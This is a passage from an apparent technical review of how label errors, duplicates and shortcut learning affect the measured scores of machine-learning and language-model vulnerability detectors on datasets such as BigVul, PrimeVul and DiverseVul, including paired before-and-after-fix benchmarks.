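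The same test is inconclusive for some other results. Devign and ReVeal had recalls of only 27% and 35% on BigVul, which either kind of error could produce. On DiverseVul, where more of the labels are correct, none of the five detectors exceeds its ceiling.

A detector can reproduce BigVul's labels without analysing what the code does. Risse and colleagues trained a simple classifier only on the number of times each word appears in a function. Training took 30 minutes on a laptop, and the classifier reached an F1 of 86% on BigVul. That F1 requires a recall of at least 75%, so the classifier must also have flagged many functions mislabelled as vulnerable. One clue might be vocabulary typical of Chromium, which accounts for a large share of BigVul's "vulnerable" labels. The same method reached 62% on Devign and only 11% on DiverseVul, so word counts predict DiverseVul's labels much less well.

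Function length is another clue to the label. Bian, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating fix reversal*, sorted PrimeVul's training functions into five groups by length. In the shortest group, 0.27% of functions were labeled vulnerable, compared with 9.38% in the longest. Ranking functions by length alone gave about the same AUC as training CodeBERT, the language model on which LineVul is built, on the dataset. Adding wordless comments to one ZIP-parsing function pushed CodeBERT's score over the alarm threshold.

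Most of PrimeVul's labels are correct, so function length in that dataset partly predicts real vulnerabilities. In a noisier dataset, length could also predict labelling errors, because an unrelated edit is more likely to touch a long function. A detector that relies on length would then flag many mislabelled functions without having learned anything specific about patches.

Das, Fabiha and colleagues (2025), in *Are We Learning the Right Features?*, came closer to measuring *g* directly. They edited code to remove the features that made it vulnerable and ran five detectors on the result. On average, about 84% of these edits left the prediction at "vulnerable". Like mislabelled functions, the edited functions are safe code that resembles what the detectors saw under the label "vulnerable" in training, though the two kinds aren't the same.

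A prompted language model that was never trained on a dataset's labels cannot have learned their errors this way. It should be closer to detector A, so noisy labels should make it look worse than it is. This prediction might fail for two reasons. The model may have seen the dataset, or the fix commits behind it, during its general training. Mislabelled functions may also look more dangerous than other safe code, since many are long or work closely with the flawed function, so a cautious model might flag them. Running the model on functions that auditors have judged mislabelled would show whether it flags them more often than ordinary safe functions.

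### Correcting a score for known errors

If researchers know how often the labels are wrong, they may be able to work back to the true score. The standard method comes from epidemiology, where Rogan and Gladen published it in 1978 as a way to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. The test's sensitivity is the share of sick people it detects, and its specificity is the share of healthy people it clears. The estimate is

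true share = (measured share + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

*The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) applies the estimator to a survey in which 12 of 225 pregnant women (5.3%) tested positive for HIV. A separate study had put the test's sensitivity at 94.1% and its specificity at 96.9%, so many of the 12 were probably false positives, and the corrected prevalence is 2.4%. But the specificity was estimated from only 32 people without HIV, and the corrected prevalence has a standard error of 3.7 percentage points, which is larger than the estimate.

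For a detector, Jain and colleagues' version solves the two equations for the independent case. With *R* for measured recall and *F* for the measured false positive rate,

*s* = ((1 − *b*)·*R* − (1 − *a*)·*F*) ÷ (*a* − *b*)

Detector A has *R* = 0.41 and *F* = 0.02, so the formula gives the correct recall, (0.41 − 0.01) ÷ 0.5 = 0.80. But the result is sensitive to *a*. Two careful audits of BigVul reported values of 0.54 and 0.39 for *a*, which would give corrected recalls of 74% and an impossible 102%, respectively.

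The formula fails for detector B, whose measured recall is 0.80. It gives (0.80 − 0.01) ÷ 0.5 = 1.58, an obviously impossible recall of 158%. The error would be harder to notice for a detector with *g* = 0.2. Its measured recall would be 50%, and the formula would correct this to 98%, which looks possible but is far from the true 80%.

Medical statisticians have encountered both problems. *Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with an imperfect reference standard* (Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues, 2021) compared two corrections for a test's sensitivity and specificity. The better one was accurate when the test's errors were independent of the reference's, but could give impossible answers when fewer than 10% of cases were positive, which is usual in vulnerability datasets. It gave a sensitivity of 109% for a dental camera used to detect decay, where about 5% of teeth were positive.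 Neither correction worked when the test and the reference tended to make the same errors.

Comparisons between models are even more fragile. Researchers now use the Rogan-Gladen method for tests in which one language model grades another's answers, as *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that measuring the grader's error rates once and applying them to every model can reverse a result. On biology questions, one grader's sensitivity and specificity added up to 1.09 for answers from Gemma 3 and 1.38 for answers from Qwen 2.5, where 1 would mean that its grades carried no information. In one comparison on these questions, a shared correction favoured the wrong model with high confidence. The method divides by the sum minus 1, so a sum close to 1 magnifies any mismatch between the models.

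Correcting detectors A and B with the same *a* and *b* makes the same mistake. Both have a true recall of 80%, but the correction gives 80% for A and 158% for B. When error rates vary between groups, Edwards and colleagues advise estimating them separately for each group. For vulnerability data, the groups could be projects or ranges of function length, but each would need its own audit. Label errors within a group might still follow patterns that a detector can learn.

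If nothing is known about *g*, recall can only be narrowed to a range between (*R* − (1 − *a*)) ÷ *a* and *R* ÷ *a*, within the limits of 0 and 100%. The range is 0 to 82% for detector A and 60 to 100% for detector B. These ranges overlap, so they don't show which detector is better. *Evaluating Classifiers by Means of Test Data with Noisy Labels* (Lam and Stork, 2003) derives bounds of this kind for a classifier's overall error rate.

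A more direct approach is to run each detector on the audited functions, excluding any in its training data, and measure *s* and *g* there. Risse and colleagues' BigVul sample has 39 vulnerable functions and 61 mislabelled ones, enough to estimate *s* to within about 16 percentage points and *g* to within about 13. Estimating *b* is much harder. Croft, Babar and Kholoosi did not audit "safe" labels because no source can reliably confirm that code is free of flaws. If *b* is near 1%, a random sample of 100 functions labelled safe would contain about one vulnerable function, and reviewers would have to recognise it without a report to guide them.

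## What happened to detectors' scores when the labels were corrected?

Zhang and Chen trained five detectors on the original labels of BigVul and DiverseVul. They scored each detector against the original test labels and then, without retraining, against labels from their own audit, in which an agent had run the code. F1 was lower with the audit labels for all five detectors on both datasets, by 0.04 to 0.27 on BigVul and 0.05 to 0.09 on DiverseVul.

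The corrected test differs from the original in both its labels and the functions it includes. Functions whose "vulnerable" label the audit overturned (the relabelled functions) now count as safe. The corrected test also leaves out duplicates, contradictory entries, and functions that the audit left undecided. To separate the effect of relabelling from the effect of these removals, Zhang and Chen also used a third test, which is the corrected test without the relabelled functions.

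| Detector | BigVul, original | BigVul, corrected without relabelled | BigVul, corrected | DiverseVul, original | DiverseVul, corrected without relabelled | DiverseVul, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeT5 | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.61 | 0.32 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| LineVul | 0.86 | 0.79 | 0.59 | 0.31 | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| DeepDFA | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.19 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Devign | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
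| ReVeal | 0.33 | 0.24 | 0.22 | 0.24 | 0.18 | 0.18 |

On BigVul, the relabelled functions account for most of the drop in CodeT5's and LineVul's scores. On DiverseVul, relabelling makes almost no difference to F1, because the audit overturned only 11% of that dataset's "vulnerable" labels. The drop on DiverseVul comes from removing the third of the labels that the audit couldn't settle. This leaves fewer vulnerable functions in the test, while the rate of false alarms on safe functions stays the same, so precision would drop even if every function that Zhang and Chen removed were truly vulnerable. The DiverseVul result is therefore weak evidence that wrong labels had inflated the scores.

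The BigVul figures for DeepDFA, Devign and ReVeal also need careful interpretation. Zhang and Chen used corrected validation labels to choose new alarm thresholds for these three detectors, so some of the detectors' predictions changed along with the labels. LineVul and CodeT5 kept their old thresholds.

### What LineVul flagged

LineVul's precision on BigVul fell from 0.907 to 0.467, while its recall stayed close to 0.81. The published rates are enough to work out what it was flagging. For every 100 confirmed vulnerabilities in the corrected test, LineVul flagged:

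- 82 of the confirmed vulnerabilities
- 26 functions that had been "safe" all along
- 67 relabelled functions

Precision is 82 out of 108, or 0.757, when the relabelled functions are excluded, and 82 out of 175, or 0.467, when they are included. Counting relabelled functions as false alarms therefore accounts for about two thirds of the fall in precision.

The remaining third, a fall in precision from 0.907 to 0.757, has two causes. The corrected test has about half as many vulnerable functions for each safe one as the original, which by itself would have lowered precision to about 0.83. LineVul also raised false alarms on 0.8% of the functions that kept their "safe" label, compared with 0.5% in the original test. The model hadn't changed, so the two tests must contain somewhat different safe functions.

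Based on the accuracy figures, the corrected test has roughly 84 relabelled functions for every 100 confirmed vulnerabilities, though rounding in the published numbers means there could be anywhere from 73 to 95. LineVul flagged 67 of those 84, or about 80%, which is about how often it flagged real vulnerabilities. It is therefore very close to the invented detector B, which repeats the dataset's errors.

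LineVul's AUC supports this. It was 0.971 without the relabelled functions and 0.960 with them, which is the drop one would expect if LineVul ranked a confirmed vulnerability above a relabelled function only about half the time. The drop is small because relabelled functions make up only about 2.5% of the safe ones, so reporting AUC alone would have hidden a halving of precision.

CodeT5 also flagged about 80% of the relabelled functions. DeepDFA flagged only about 30% of them, with a recall of 69%, so the correction lowered its score only slightly and it moved from third place to first. The corrected labels changed which detector looked best, although the comparison isn't fair, because DeepDFA had a new threshold and can only process functions for which its tools can build a graph.

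On DiverseVul, LineVul flagged about 45% of the relabelled functions, 40% of the confirmed vulnerabilities and 7% of the other safe functions. It seems to have learned the label errors here too, but they were too few to affect its F1 much.

These results rely on the agent's verdicts, but an earlier experiment with human verdicts supports the same conclusion. For *Data Quality for Software Vulnerability Datasets*, Croft, Babar and Kholoosi trained LineVul and tested it only on the functions whose labels they had checked by hand. Every function in this test was originally labeled "vulnerable", so under those labels every warning counted as correct and precision was 100%.

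| Dataset | Labels judged correct | LineVul's precision on corrected labels |
|---|---|---|
| Devign | 80% | 71% |
| BigVul | 54% | 50% |
| D2A | 29% | 20% |

Flagging functions from these samples at random would have given the precision shown in the middle column. LineVul did no better than that on any of the three datasets. With 70 functions per dataset, the shortfalls may be due to chance, but there is no sign that LineVul could identify the real vulnerabilities.

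Recall didn't change significantly, which is further evidence that LineVul flags safe functions mislabelled as vulnerable and truly vulnerable functions at similar rates. Recall would not stay level otherwise. Croft, Babar and Kholoosi attribute the result to an unchanged number of missed vulnerabilities, which isn't quite right, because a missed function stops counting as a miss when a reviewer relabels it as safe.

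### Scoring well without finding the flaw

A detector that had learned to recognise the flaw should not flag four out of five functions that don't contain it. A detector could do so if it had learned some other feature that mislabelled and vulnerable functions share, which researchers call shortcut learning.

On two of three datasets, the word-count classifier that Risse and colleagues trained came close to the best published detectors.

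| Dataset | F1 from word counts | Best published F1 |
|---|---|---|
| BigVul | 0.86 | 0.96 |
| Devign | 0.62 | 0.68 |
| DiverseVul | 0.11 | 0.48 |

Word counts discard the order of the statements, and with it most of the information about whether a check comes before the operation it protects. On BigVul and Devign, losing that information lowers the score by 0.10 or less. Risse and colleagues say they have proved only that a model could get a high score through such shortcuts, not that published detectors rely on them.

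LineVul's behaviour on the relabelled functions makes it more likely that detectors rely on word counts. But word counts can't be the whole explanation, because a simpler classifier based on them works badly on DiverseVul, where LineVul still flagged many relabelled functions. LineVul must have used some cue that the simpler classifier couldn't learn.

Shortcuts can also work on a dataset with mostly correct labels, as function length does on PrimeVul. Correcting the labels stops a detector from gaining points by repeating label errors, but it can still gain points by guessing from vocabulary or length. Risse and colleagues used the original labels, so their classifier's score of 0.86 on BigVul includes points from both sources. Scoring the same classifier on corrected labels would show how much of the 0.86 came from label errors.

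### Retraining on corrected labels

Zhang and Chen also retrained each detector on the corrected labels. F1 on the corrected test set rose after retraining for four of the five detectors on each dataset. The table gives the change on that test set and on the test set without relabelled functions.

| Detector | BigVul, corrected | BigVul, without relabelled | DiverseVul, corrected | DiverseVul, without relabelled |
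|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeT5 | +0.095 | −0.035 | −0.015 | −0.018 |
| LineVul | +0.071 | −0.071 | +0.021 | +0.017 |
| DeepDFA | +0.012 | +0.017 | +0.090 | +0.091 |
| Devign | +0.006 | −0.007 | +0.020 | +0.019 |
| ReVeal | −0.025 | −0.039 | +0.012 | +0.012 |

On BigVul, the gains of CodeT5, LineVul and Devign turn into losses when the relabelled functions are removed from the test. LineVul's score falls because nearly all its improvement was on those functions, while it found fewer real vulnerabilities. For every 100 confirmed vulnerabilities, the retrained version found 66, down from 82. It flagged 19 of the functions that had always been labelled "safe", down from 26, and 14 relabelled functions, down from 67.

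Some of that lost recall may be due to the smaller training set, since the audit confirmed fewer than half of BigVul's "vulnerable" labels. LineVul may have learned from the relabelled functions that an edit near a flaw doesn't make a function vulnerable. But many of BigVul's wrong labels come from Chromium, so it could also have replaced the old shortcut with a new one, by learning to label code that looks like Chromium's as safe.

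The gains on DiverseVul are more robust, with four of the five detectors still scoring higher on the test without relabelled functions. DeepDFA gained the most. It flagged far fewer functions, with recall falling from 61% to 30% and precision rising from 7% to 18%. Its AUC also rose, from 0.74 to 0.80, so a stricter threshold can't be the only reason for the improvement.

Each of these figures comes from a single training run. Two runs of the same detector on the same data can give different scores, and Zhang and Chen did not measure by how much. A difference as small as Devign's 0.007 may only reflect this variation, and even the larger differences need to be confirmed with repeated runs.

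The detectors did not perform well with corrected labels either. Zhang and Chen merged the corrected versions of BigVul, PrimeVul and DiverseVul. The best of the five detectors on the merged data was CodeT5, with a precision of 45% and a recall of 40%. LineVul found only 17% of the vulnerable functions.

### Other attempts to clean the training data

An experiment can isolate the effect of training labels if it changes only those labels and keeps a trustworthy test set fixed. Joshy, Alam and colleagues (2023), in *ActiveClean*, came close to this with the FFmpeg part of Devign. Their tool classifies each line changed by a commit as related or unrelated to the vulnerability. If more than half of a function's changed lines are unrelated, it flags the function's "vulnerable" label as a suspected error.

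Joshy and colleagues trained LineVul on about 9,500 FFmpeg functions, once with Devign's labels and once with labels cleaned by a tool, and tested both versions on the same hand-labelled functions. With the cleaned labels, F1 rose from 83% to 87%, and LineVul identified 238 functions correctly instead of 220. When they checked 50 of the tool's 468 proposed corrections, they agreed with 29, rejected 13 and couldn't decide on eight. The modest gain from this imperfect cleaning suggests that wrong training labels do some harm, though the test covered only one project and one detector.

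Li et al. compared cleaned and uncleaned training data using GraphCodeBERT, a relative of CodeBERT that also learns how data moves between variables. They trained one version on CleanVul and another on the keyword-selected commits they had filtered to create it, then tested both on other datasets with mostly correct labels.

| Test set | Accuracy, uncleaned training | Accuracy, cleaned training | F1, uncleaned training | F1, cleaned training |
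|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVEN | 52.2% | 62.1% | 54.3% | 69.9% |
| PrimeVul | 52.4% | 54.7% | 40.5% | 59.6% |

These tests have equal numbers of vulnerable and safe functions, so guessing gives an accuracy of 50%, and flagging every function gives an F1 of 67%. On PrimeVul, the retrained model's F1 was 19 points higher, but both versions scored below 67%, and most of the gain comes from the retrained model flagging more functions. Accuracy rose by only two points on PrimeVul and by a more convincing ten on SVEN. The filter also changed which kinds of code the model learned from, for instance by removing test code, so better labels may not account for all of the gain.

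In the same study, label noise made one detector look worse. The version trained on CleanVul was 69% accurate on CleanVul's own test functions and 57% accurate on the uncleaned ones. The likely reason is that the data consists of pairs, a function before a commit and the same function after it. If the commit wasn't a security fix, nothing in the code indicates which version is labeled "vulnerable", so a detector gets about half of these right. A detector that is right 69% of the time on the 29% of uncleaned changes that were real fixes, and 50% of the time on the rest, would have an expected accuracy of 0.29 × 69% + 0.71 × 50%, or about 55%, close to the measured 57%.

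BigVul's errors had the opposite effect because most of its safe functions were never part of a fix, so a detector can score well by recognising patched code.

### From 68% to 3%

Ding and colleagues trained StarCoder2, a seven-billion-parameter language model for code, on BigVul. Its F1 was 68.26% on BigVul's test functions and 3.09% on PrimeVul's. Training it on PrimeVul instead raised its PrimeVul F1 only to 18.05%. Four other models followed the same pattern, with F1 scores of 63–67% on BigVul, 2–6% on PrimeVul, and 20–21% on PrimeVul after training on it.

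PrimeVul's labels are much more accurate than BigVul's, but the two tests differ in several other ways:

- **Copies.** Of the vulnerable functions in BigVul's test portion, 12.7% also appear in its training portion. PrimeVul has no such copies.
- **Dates.** The BigVul split is random, so a detector can train on later code than it is tested on. PrimeVul's test functions come from the newest tenth of its commits, and functions from one commit always stay in the same portion.
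- **Class balance.** About 5.8% of BigVul's functions have the label "vulnerable", compared with 2.7% of those in PrimeVul's test portion.
- **Selection.** PrimeVul's stricter labelling rules leave out many complicated fixes.

The lower share of vulnerable functions would have reduced StarCoder2's F1 from 68% to about 56% even if the model had kept the recall and false positive rate implied by its BigVul results. Ding and colleagues tried to rule out imbalance by penalising a smaller model, UniXcoder, up to 40 times more for errors on vulnerable functions during training. Its F1 rose from 21% to 26% at best. Imbalance in training therefore wasn't the main obstacle, but the penalty didn't change the mix of functions in the test.

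The rest of the fall is mostly in recall. After training on BigVul, StarCoder2 flagged fewer than 2% of the vulnerable functions in PrimeVul's pairs of old and repaired code. Wrong labels in the BigVul test can't explain that, because LineVul still found 82% of BigVul's confirmed vulnerabilities after Zhang and Chen removed such labels. What detectors learn from BigVul seems to work on real vulnerabilities in BigVul but fail on newer code chosen by different rules.

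BigVul's wrong labels may partly explain the fall from 68% to 3%, since a detector trained on them learns to recognise the wrong things. The shortcuts, the copies and the change in dates may also have contributed. Ding and colleagues changed all of these at once, so the fall doesn't measure the effect of label noise, although papers sometimes cite it as if it did.

### How much do duplicates explain?

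Croft, Babar and Kholoosi tested duplication separately by comparing LineVul's scores with and without the test functions that had a near copy with the same label in the training data. The scores are Matthews correlation coefficients, averaged over repeated random splits.

| Dataset | With duplicates | Without duplicates |
|---|---|---|
| BigVul | 0.830 | 0.829 |
| Devign | 0.284 | 0.244 |
| Juliet | 0.909 | 0.814 |
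| D2A | 0.774 | 0.141 |

Duplicates explain most of the score on D2A but almost none of LineVul's high scores on BigVul, even though Ding and colleagues found copies there. This experiment kept the wrong labels, so the BigVul result means that LineVul can reproduce the dataset's labels, right or wrong, on functions it hasn't seen.

In a further experiment, Croft, Babar and Kholoosi removed contradictory labels, deleting "safe" entries whose exact text also appeared as "vulnerable". LineVul's coefficient on BigVul went from 0.826 to 0.833, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. On D2A, where nearly half the entries conflict, LineVul detected no vulnerable functions at first, but removing the contradictions from its training data raised its coefficient from 0 to 0.748. D2A still contained duplicates, however, and the previous experiment suggests that most of this score came from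 recognising copies.

Merging datasets can make duplication much worse. In *R+R*, Yadav and Wilson (2025) examined a combination of BigVul and CVEfixes that several teams had used to train models that repair vulnerabilities. The two sources contain many of the same fixes. Even after removing repeats within each portion, they found 796 of the 1,615 test functions in the training data. The repair model VulRepair had reportedly matched the developers' fix exactly in 44% of cases. That fell to 13% when they removed the shared functions from the test set, and to 9% when they removed them from the training set instead. Removing the shared functions would probably lower a detector's accuracy less, because a detector only has to answer yes or no, while a repair model can reproduce a memorised fix word for word.

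## Does comparing a function with its patched version give a fair test of language models?

A detector can score well on BigVul by recognising the kind of code that developers patch, without finding the flaw. The paired test is meant to prevent this. A model classifies the versions of a function from before and after the fix commit, in separate requests, and gets credit only if it labels the first vulnerable and the second not vulnerable. Both versions come from the same project and share most of their text, so a model that relies on vocabulary or function size will usually give them the same label and fail.

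Ding and colleagues built this test into PrimeVul because many fixes only change a buffer size, correct a data type or add a check. They matched vulnerable functions with their repaired versions and kept 5,480 pairs whose two versions had at least 80% of their text in common. Each pair has four possible outcomes:

| Outcome | Version before the fix | Version after the fix |
|---|---|---|
| Pair-correct | Flagged | Cleared |
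| Both flagged | Flagged | Flagged |
| Both cleared | Cleared | Cleared |
| Reversed | Cleared | Flagged |

The five detectors that Ding and colleagues trained on PrimeVul classified both versions correctly in only 1–3% of its pairs and labeled both safe in 84–88%. Detectors trained on BigVul did far better on BigVul's own pairs, getting 23–41% right. At most 57% of BigVul's "vulnerable" labels are correct, so 41% is suspiciously high. BigVul's random split may explain part of that score, because it can put the repaired version of a test function in the training data. Testing on pairs therefore doesn't prevent every shortcut when the training data comes from the same source.

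### How wrong labels limit the score

When a fix commit only adds a debugging message to a function, as happened with three of the four Zstandard functions, the dataset labels the old version "vulnerable" and the new one "safe", though neither has the flaw. A model that is always right labels both safe and so fails the pair. It also fails if the fix didn't work or the function has a second flaw, because it then correctly labels both vulnerable.

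A pair is valid if the old version is vulnerable and the new one isn't. A perfect model's pair-correct score equals the share of valid pairs. In VulnPatchPairs, where Ding and colleagues judged only 36% of the "vulnerable" labels correct, a perfect model could score at most about 36%. If all the repaired versions are safe, its F1 would be 2 × 0.36 ÷ 1.36, or 0.53, which is lower than the 0.67 a model would get by flagging every function.

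Label noise can't inflate a paired score the way it inflated LineVul's F1 on BigVul. A detector that flags harmless code because it looks like patched code will normally flag it both before and after the commit, so it gets no credit.

### What a guesser would score

Random guessing is a misleading baseline for a model that flags most of the code it is given. Ding and colleagues compared GPT-4 with random guessing on PrimeVul's pairs and concluded that it was no better. When asked to reason step by step, GPT-4 got 12.9% of the pairs right, while random guessing got 22.7%.

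Cichoń and Dmitruk (2026), in *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model*, use a more general guesser, which flags any function with probability *p*, whichever version it is. Its two answers are independent, so its expected results are:

- pair-correct: *p*(1 − *p*)
- reversed: *p*(1 − *p*)
- both flagged: *p*²
- both cleared: (1 − *p*)²

Its F1 follows from the same assumption. Among *n* pairs, it flags about 2*np* functions, and *np* of them are among the *n* labelled vulnerable, so:

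F1 = 2*np* ÷ (2*np* + *n*) = 2*p* ÷ (1 + 2*p*)

| Share of functions flagged (*p*) | Pair-correct | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.09 | 0.17 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 90% | 0.09 | 0.64 |
| 100% | 0.00 | 0.67 |

A guesser can always raise its F1 by flagging more functions, but its pair-correct score peaks at 0.25 and then falls to zero. Cichoń and Dmitruk therefore also report a net score, pair-correct minus reversed, which averages zero for a guesser however often it flags functions. GPT-4 reversed 8.3% of the pairs in Ding and colleagues' test, so its net score was 4.6 points, compared with about −2 for the random guesser. GPT-4 therefore did slightly better than guessing, even though it got fewer pairs right than a coin toss would.

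The net score also makes the effect of label noise easier to calculate. If a pair isn't valid, a model should usually be as likely to flag the old version as the new one, so correct and reversed answers should cancel out on average. The measured net score is then about *v* times the net score on valid pairs.

### Sixty-eight models on paired benchmarks

Cichoń and Dmitruk tested seven models through their developers' or hosts' online interfaces: GPT-5.2, Grok 4.3, Claude Opus 4.8, two DeepSeek models (V3.2 and R1), Qwen3-Coder and the much smaller Qwen3-8B. Newer models now exist, including Claude Opus 5.0, which Zhang and Chen used for their label audit.

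The seven models judged pairs from six benchmarks. Four of these, PrimeVul, VulnPatchPairs, PairVul and JitVul, take their pairs from fix commits, and Cichoń and Dmitruk drew 200 pairs from each. SecLLMHolmes has 33 hand-picked pairs. For the sixth benchmark, Cichoń and Dmitruk pooled 5,705 pairs from several sources and drew 1,000 of them. They also ran 61 open models, with 1.5 to 36 billion parameters, on those 1,000 pairs.

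Every model got the same instructions and only the text of one function at a time, and had to begin its answer with a line stating "vulnerable" or "not vulnerable". Cichoń and Dmitruk asked each model about each version three times and took the majority answer. The table gives the results on the 1,000 pooled pairs.

| Model | Pair-correct | Both flagged | Both cleared | Reversed | Net score | F1 |
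|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.3 | 0.254 | 0.530 | 0.179 | 0.037 | 0.217 | 0.667 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.177 | 0.533 | 0.271 | 0.019 | 0.158 | 0.628 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.173 | 0.670 | 0.100 | 0.047 | 0.126 | 0.661 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.207 | 0.443 | 0.237 | 0.112 | 0.095 | 0.590 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.111 | 0.819 | 0.051 | 0.019 | 0.092 | 0.672 |
| Qwen3-Coder | 0.102 | 0.411 | 0.453 | 0.034 | 0.068 | 0.524 |
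| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.082 | 0.674 | 0.188 | 0.056 | 0.026 | 0.608 |

GPT-5.2 has the highest F1 in the table because it flagged nearly everything, but it got only slightly more pairs right than Qwen3-Coder, which has the lowest F1. Qwen3-8B got more pairs right than Claude Opus 4.8 but also reversed six times as many pairs, which suggests that more of its correct pairs were luck.

Across all 42 combinations of model and benchmark, F1 ranged from 0.36 to 0.68, and pair-correct, the share of pairs in which the model labeled both versions correctly, ranged from 0.06 to 0.25. F1 had a rank correlation of +0.86 with the share of pairs in which the model flagged both versions, but only +0.16 with pair-correct (95% interval −0.16 to +0.46). On these balanced sets, F1 mostly measured how readily a model flags code as vulnerable.

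Among the 61 open models, pair-correct ranged from 0.00 to 0.27. Seven open models that their developers had tuned for security work had net scores between −0.03 and +0.04, and the best open models matched Grok 4.3. For 37 of all 68 models, the net score was statistically indistinguishable from zero. But most models gave the two versions the same answer more often than independent guessing would, and for 64 of the 68 the excess agreement was too large to be chance, so they weren't simply guessing. Their answers depended mainly on the text that the two versions share, and the patch rarely changed them.

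Cichoń and Dmitruk checked whether their procedure had caused the low scores. When another language model read each analysis and decided its verdict, pair-correct changed by a median of 0.001. Cutting GPT-5.2's maximum output from 32,768 tokens to 1,024 lowered its score by about 0.02 on 90 pairs, a difference that could be due to chance. They used only one wording of the instructions, so the effect of wording is unknown.

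### Are wrong labels the main cause?

Half of the 1,000 pairs in the pooled set come from vulnerabilities that someone had reproduced by running the program. Of these, 367 are from ARVO, a collection of reproduced crashes from Google's automated testing service OSS-Fuzz, and Cichoń and Dmitruk reproduced the other 133 themselves. The remaining 500 pairs have labels inferred from fix commits. Comparing scores on the two halves would directly test the effect of label noise by showing whether models do better when the labels have stronger support, but Cichoń and Dmitruk don't report this comparison.

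The models' overall results still limit how many of the verified pairs they could have got right. GPT-5.2 got 111 of the 1,000 pairs right, so even if all 111 were in the verified half, it got only 22% of that half right. By the same reasoning, Claude Opus 4.8 got at most 35% and Grok 4.3 at most 51%. The true figures are probably much lower, since the models are unlikely to have failed every pair in the other half. The verified labels may also contain errors, because the flaw behind a crash may be in a different function from the one in the pair.

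PrimeVul and VulnPatchPairs allow a rougher comparison. Zhang and Chen's agent confirmed 92% of PrimeVul's "vulnerable" labels, while Ding and colleagues accepted 36% of those in VulnPatchPairs. The models' pair-correct scores ranged from 0.07 to 0.18 on PrimeVul and from 0.08 to 0.15 on VulnPatchPairs, and the seven-model average was about 0.12 on both. If label errors were the main obstacle, the models should have done much better on PrimeVul.

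The average net score is lower on VulnPatchPairs (0.05) than on PrimeVul (0.07), as expected given that its labels are less accurate. Dividing each score by the benchmark's label accuracy gives a rough estimate of the score on valid pairs, about 0.07 for PrimeVul and 0.13 for VulnPatchPairs. Both estimates are still low. The two benchmarks also contain different code, and with 200 pairs from each, small differences could be due to chance.

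PrimeVul's 92% may overstate the share of valid pairs, because it can include functions that were still vulnerable after the fix. The correct answer for such a pair is to flag both versions. But these pairs alone could explain Grok 4.3's score of 0.18 on PrimeVul only if about four in five fixes left the function vulnerable, which is hard to believe.

The kind of mistake the models made supports the same conclusion. The most common label error is a harmless function labelled "vulnerable", and a good model would judge both the original and patched versions of that function safe. On the pooled set, six of the seven models flagged both versions as vulnerable more often than they judged both safe. GPT-5.2 flagged both in 82% of pairs and judged both safe in 5%.

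Cichoń and Dmitruk cite a much higher score on PrimeVul, from a system by Wang and Huang that got 64% of the 435 test pairs right. The system uses several language-model agents and first writes out how the code is supposed to behave. Unless that description drew on the fix, the result suggests that most of these pairs are valid and that a system can tell the vulnerable and patched versions apart.

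### What happens when the model gets more context?

A more likely reason models flag both versions is that a function often looks unsafe without the rest of the program. Ding and colleagues acknowledged that testing a model on a single function may mean asking it "an impossible question". *Everything You Wanted to Know About LLM-based Vulnerability Detection* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of how missing context can make a repaired function look unsafe.

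CVE-2017-7875 is an out-of-bounds write in the function enl_ipc_get. The function adds up the length of incoming text in a 16-bit number, which wraps round to a small value once the text exceeds 64 kilobytes, so it requests too little memory and copies the text past the end. The developers fixed this by using a larger number type. When Li and colleagues showed GPT-4o only the repaired function, it flagged a risk that erealloc, which the function calls to request memory, might fail and return a null pointer. That would be a reasonable concern with the standard realloc, but this program's erealloc stops the program if the request fails, so it never returns a null pointer after a failed request.

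GPT-4o also flagged the old version, but for the wrong reason. Even with erealloc's code available, it reported that an input might be shorter than 12 bytes and missed the overflow. An ordinary paired test would count that answer as correct.

To test models with more context, Li and colleagues collected 2,000 pairs and added the functions that each function calls, down to two levels, along with the macros, type definitions and global variables it depends on. The functions averaged 1,574 tokens and the added context averaged 13,249. They ran 13 models from the Qwen, Llama, DeepSeek and OpenAI families, all from early 2025 or before, on 400 of the pairs.

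Given only the function, most models were 50–55% accurate, close to chance. In the full version of the test, DeepSeek-R1 reached 67% accuracy and got 37% of the pairs right. Li and colleagues checked 50 of their pairs by hand and found 98% of the labels correct, so wrong labels can't explain most of the remaining failures.

Context wasn't the only change, however. The full test also differed in three other ways:

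- The instructions described the type of weakness to look for, and comments in the code marked the statements connected with the flaw.
- GPT-4o, acting as a grader with access to the CVE description and the fix, checked whether the model's explanation matched the real flaw.
- If the model warned about some other flaw in the repaired version, the warning didn't count as a false alarm. The model was told to disregard it and try again, up to four times.

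The first and third changes make the test easier and the second makes it harder, so the 37% doesn't measure the effect of context alone. The 25% that Li and colleagues use as a random baseline isn't a fair comparison either, because random guessing can't supply a correct explanation. The share of pairs with both versions flagged fell to about 10%, probably in part because the third change meant that many warnings about the repaired code no longer counted.

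The context Li and colleagues supplied was also incomplete. It left out the function's callers and only marked which of the function's inputs were unrelated to the flaw. In Risse and colleagues' audit, 64 of the 151 confirmed vulnerabilities depended on what callers could pass in, so models might still lack the information needed to judge many such cases.

### Do models notice the patch?

A model that flags both versions may have overlooked the patch or judged it inadequate. Li and colleagues examined repaired functions that one of two models, DeepSeek-R1 or the older DeepSeek-V3, wrongly flagged and the other cleared. DeepSeek-V3's explanation did not address the patch in 6 of its 16 errors. The same was true of 2 of DeepSeek-R1's 21 errors. In the other 19, DeepSeek-R1 discussed the patch but wrongly concluded that the flaw remained, and in some of those cases it first reached the right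 answer and then changed it.

These models had extra context and comments pointing to the relevant statements. To see what a model extracts from the function alone, Cichoń and Dmitruk examined the activations (the numbers a network computes internally as it processes the code) of six open models. They trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to score functions from these activations, and tested it on different projects from those used in training. The probe succeeded on a pair if it scored the old version higher than the new one.

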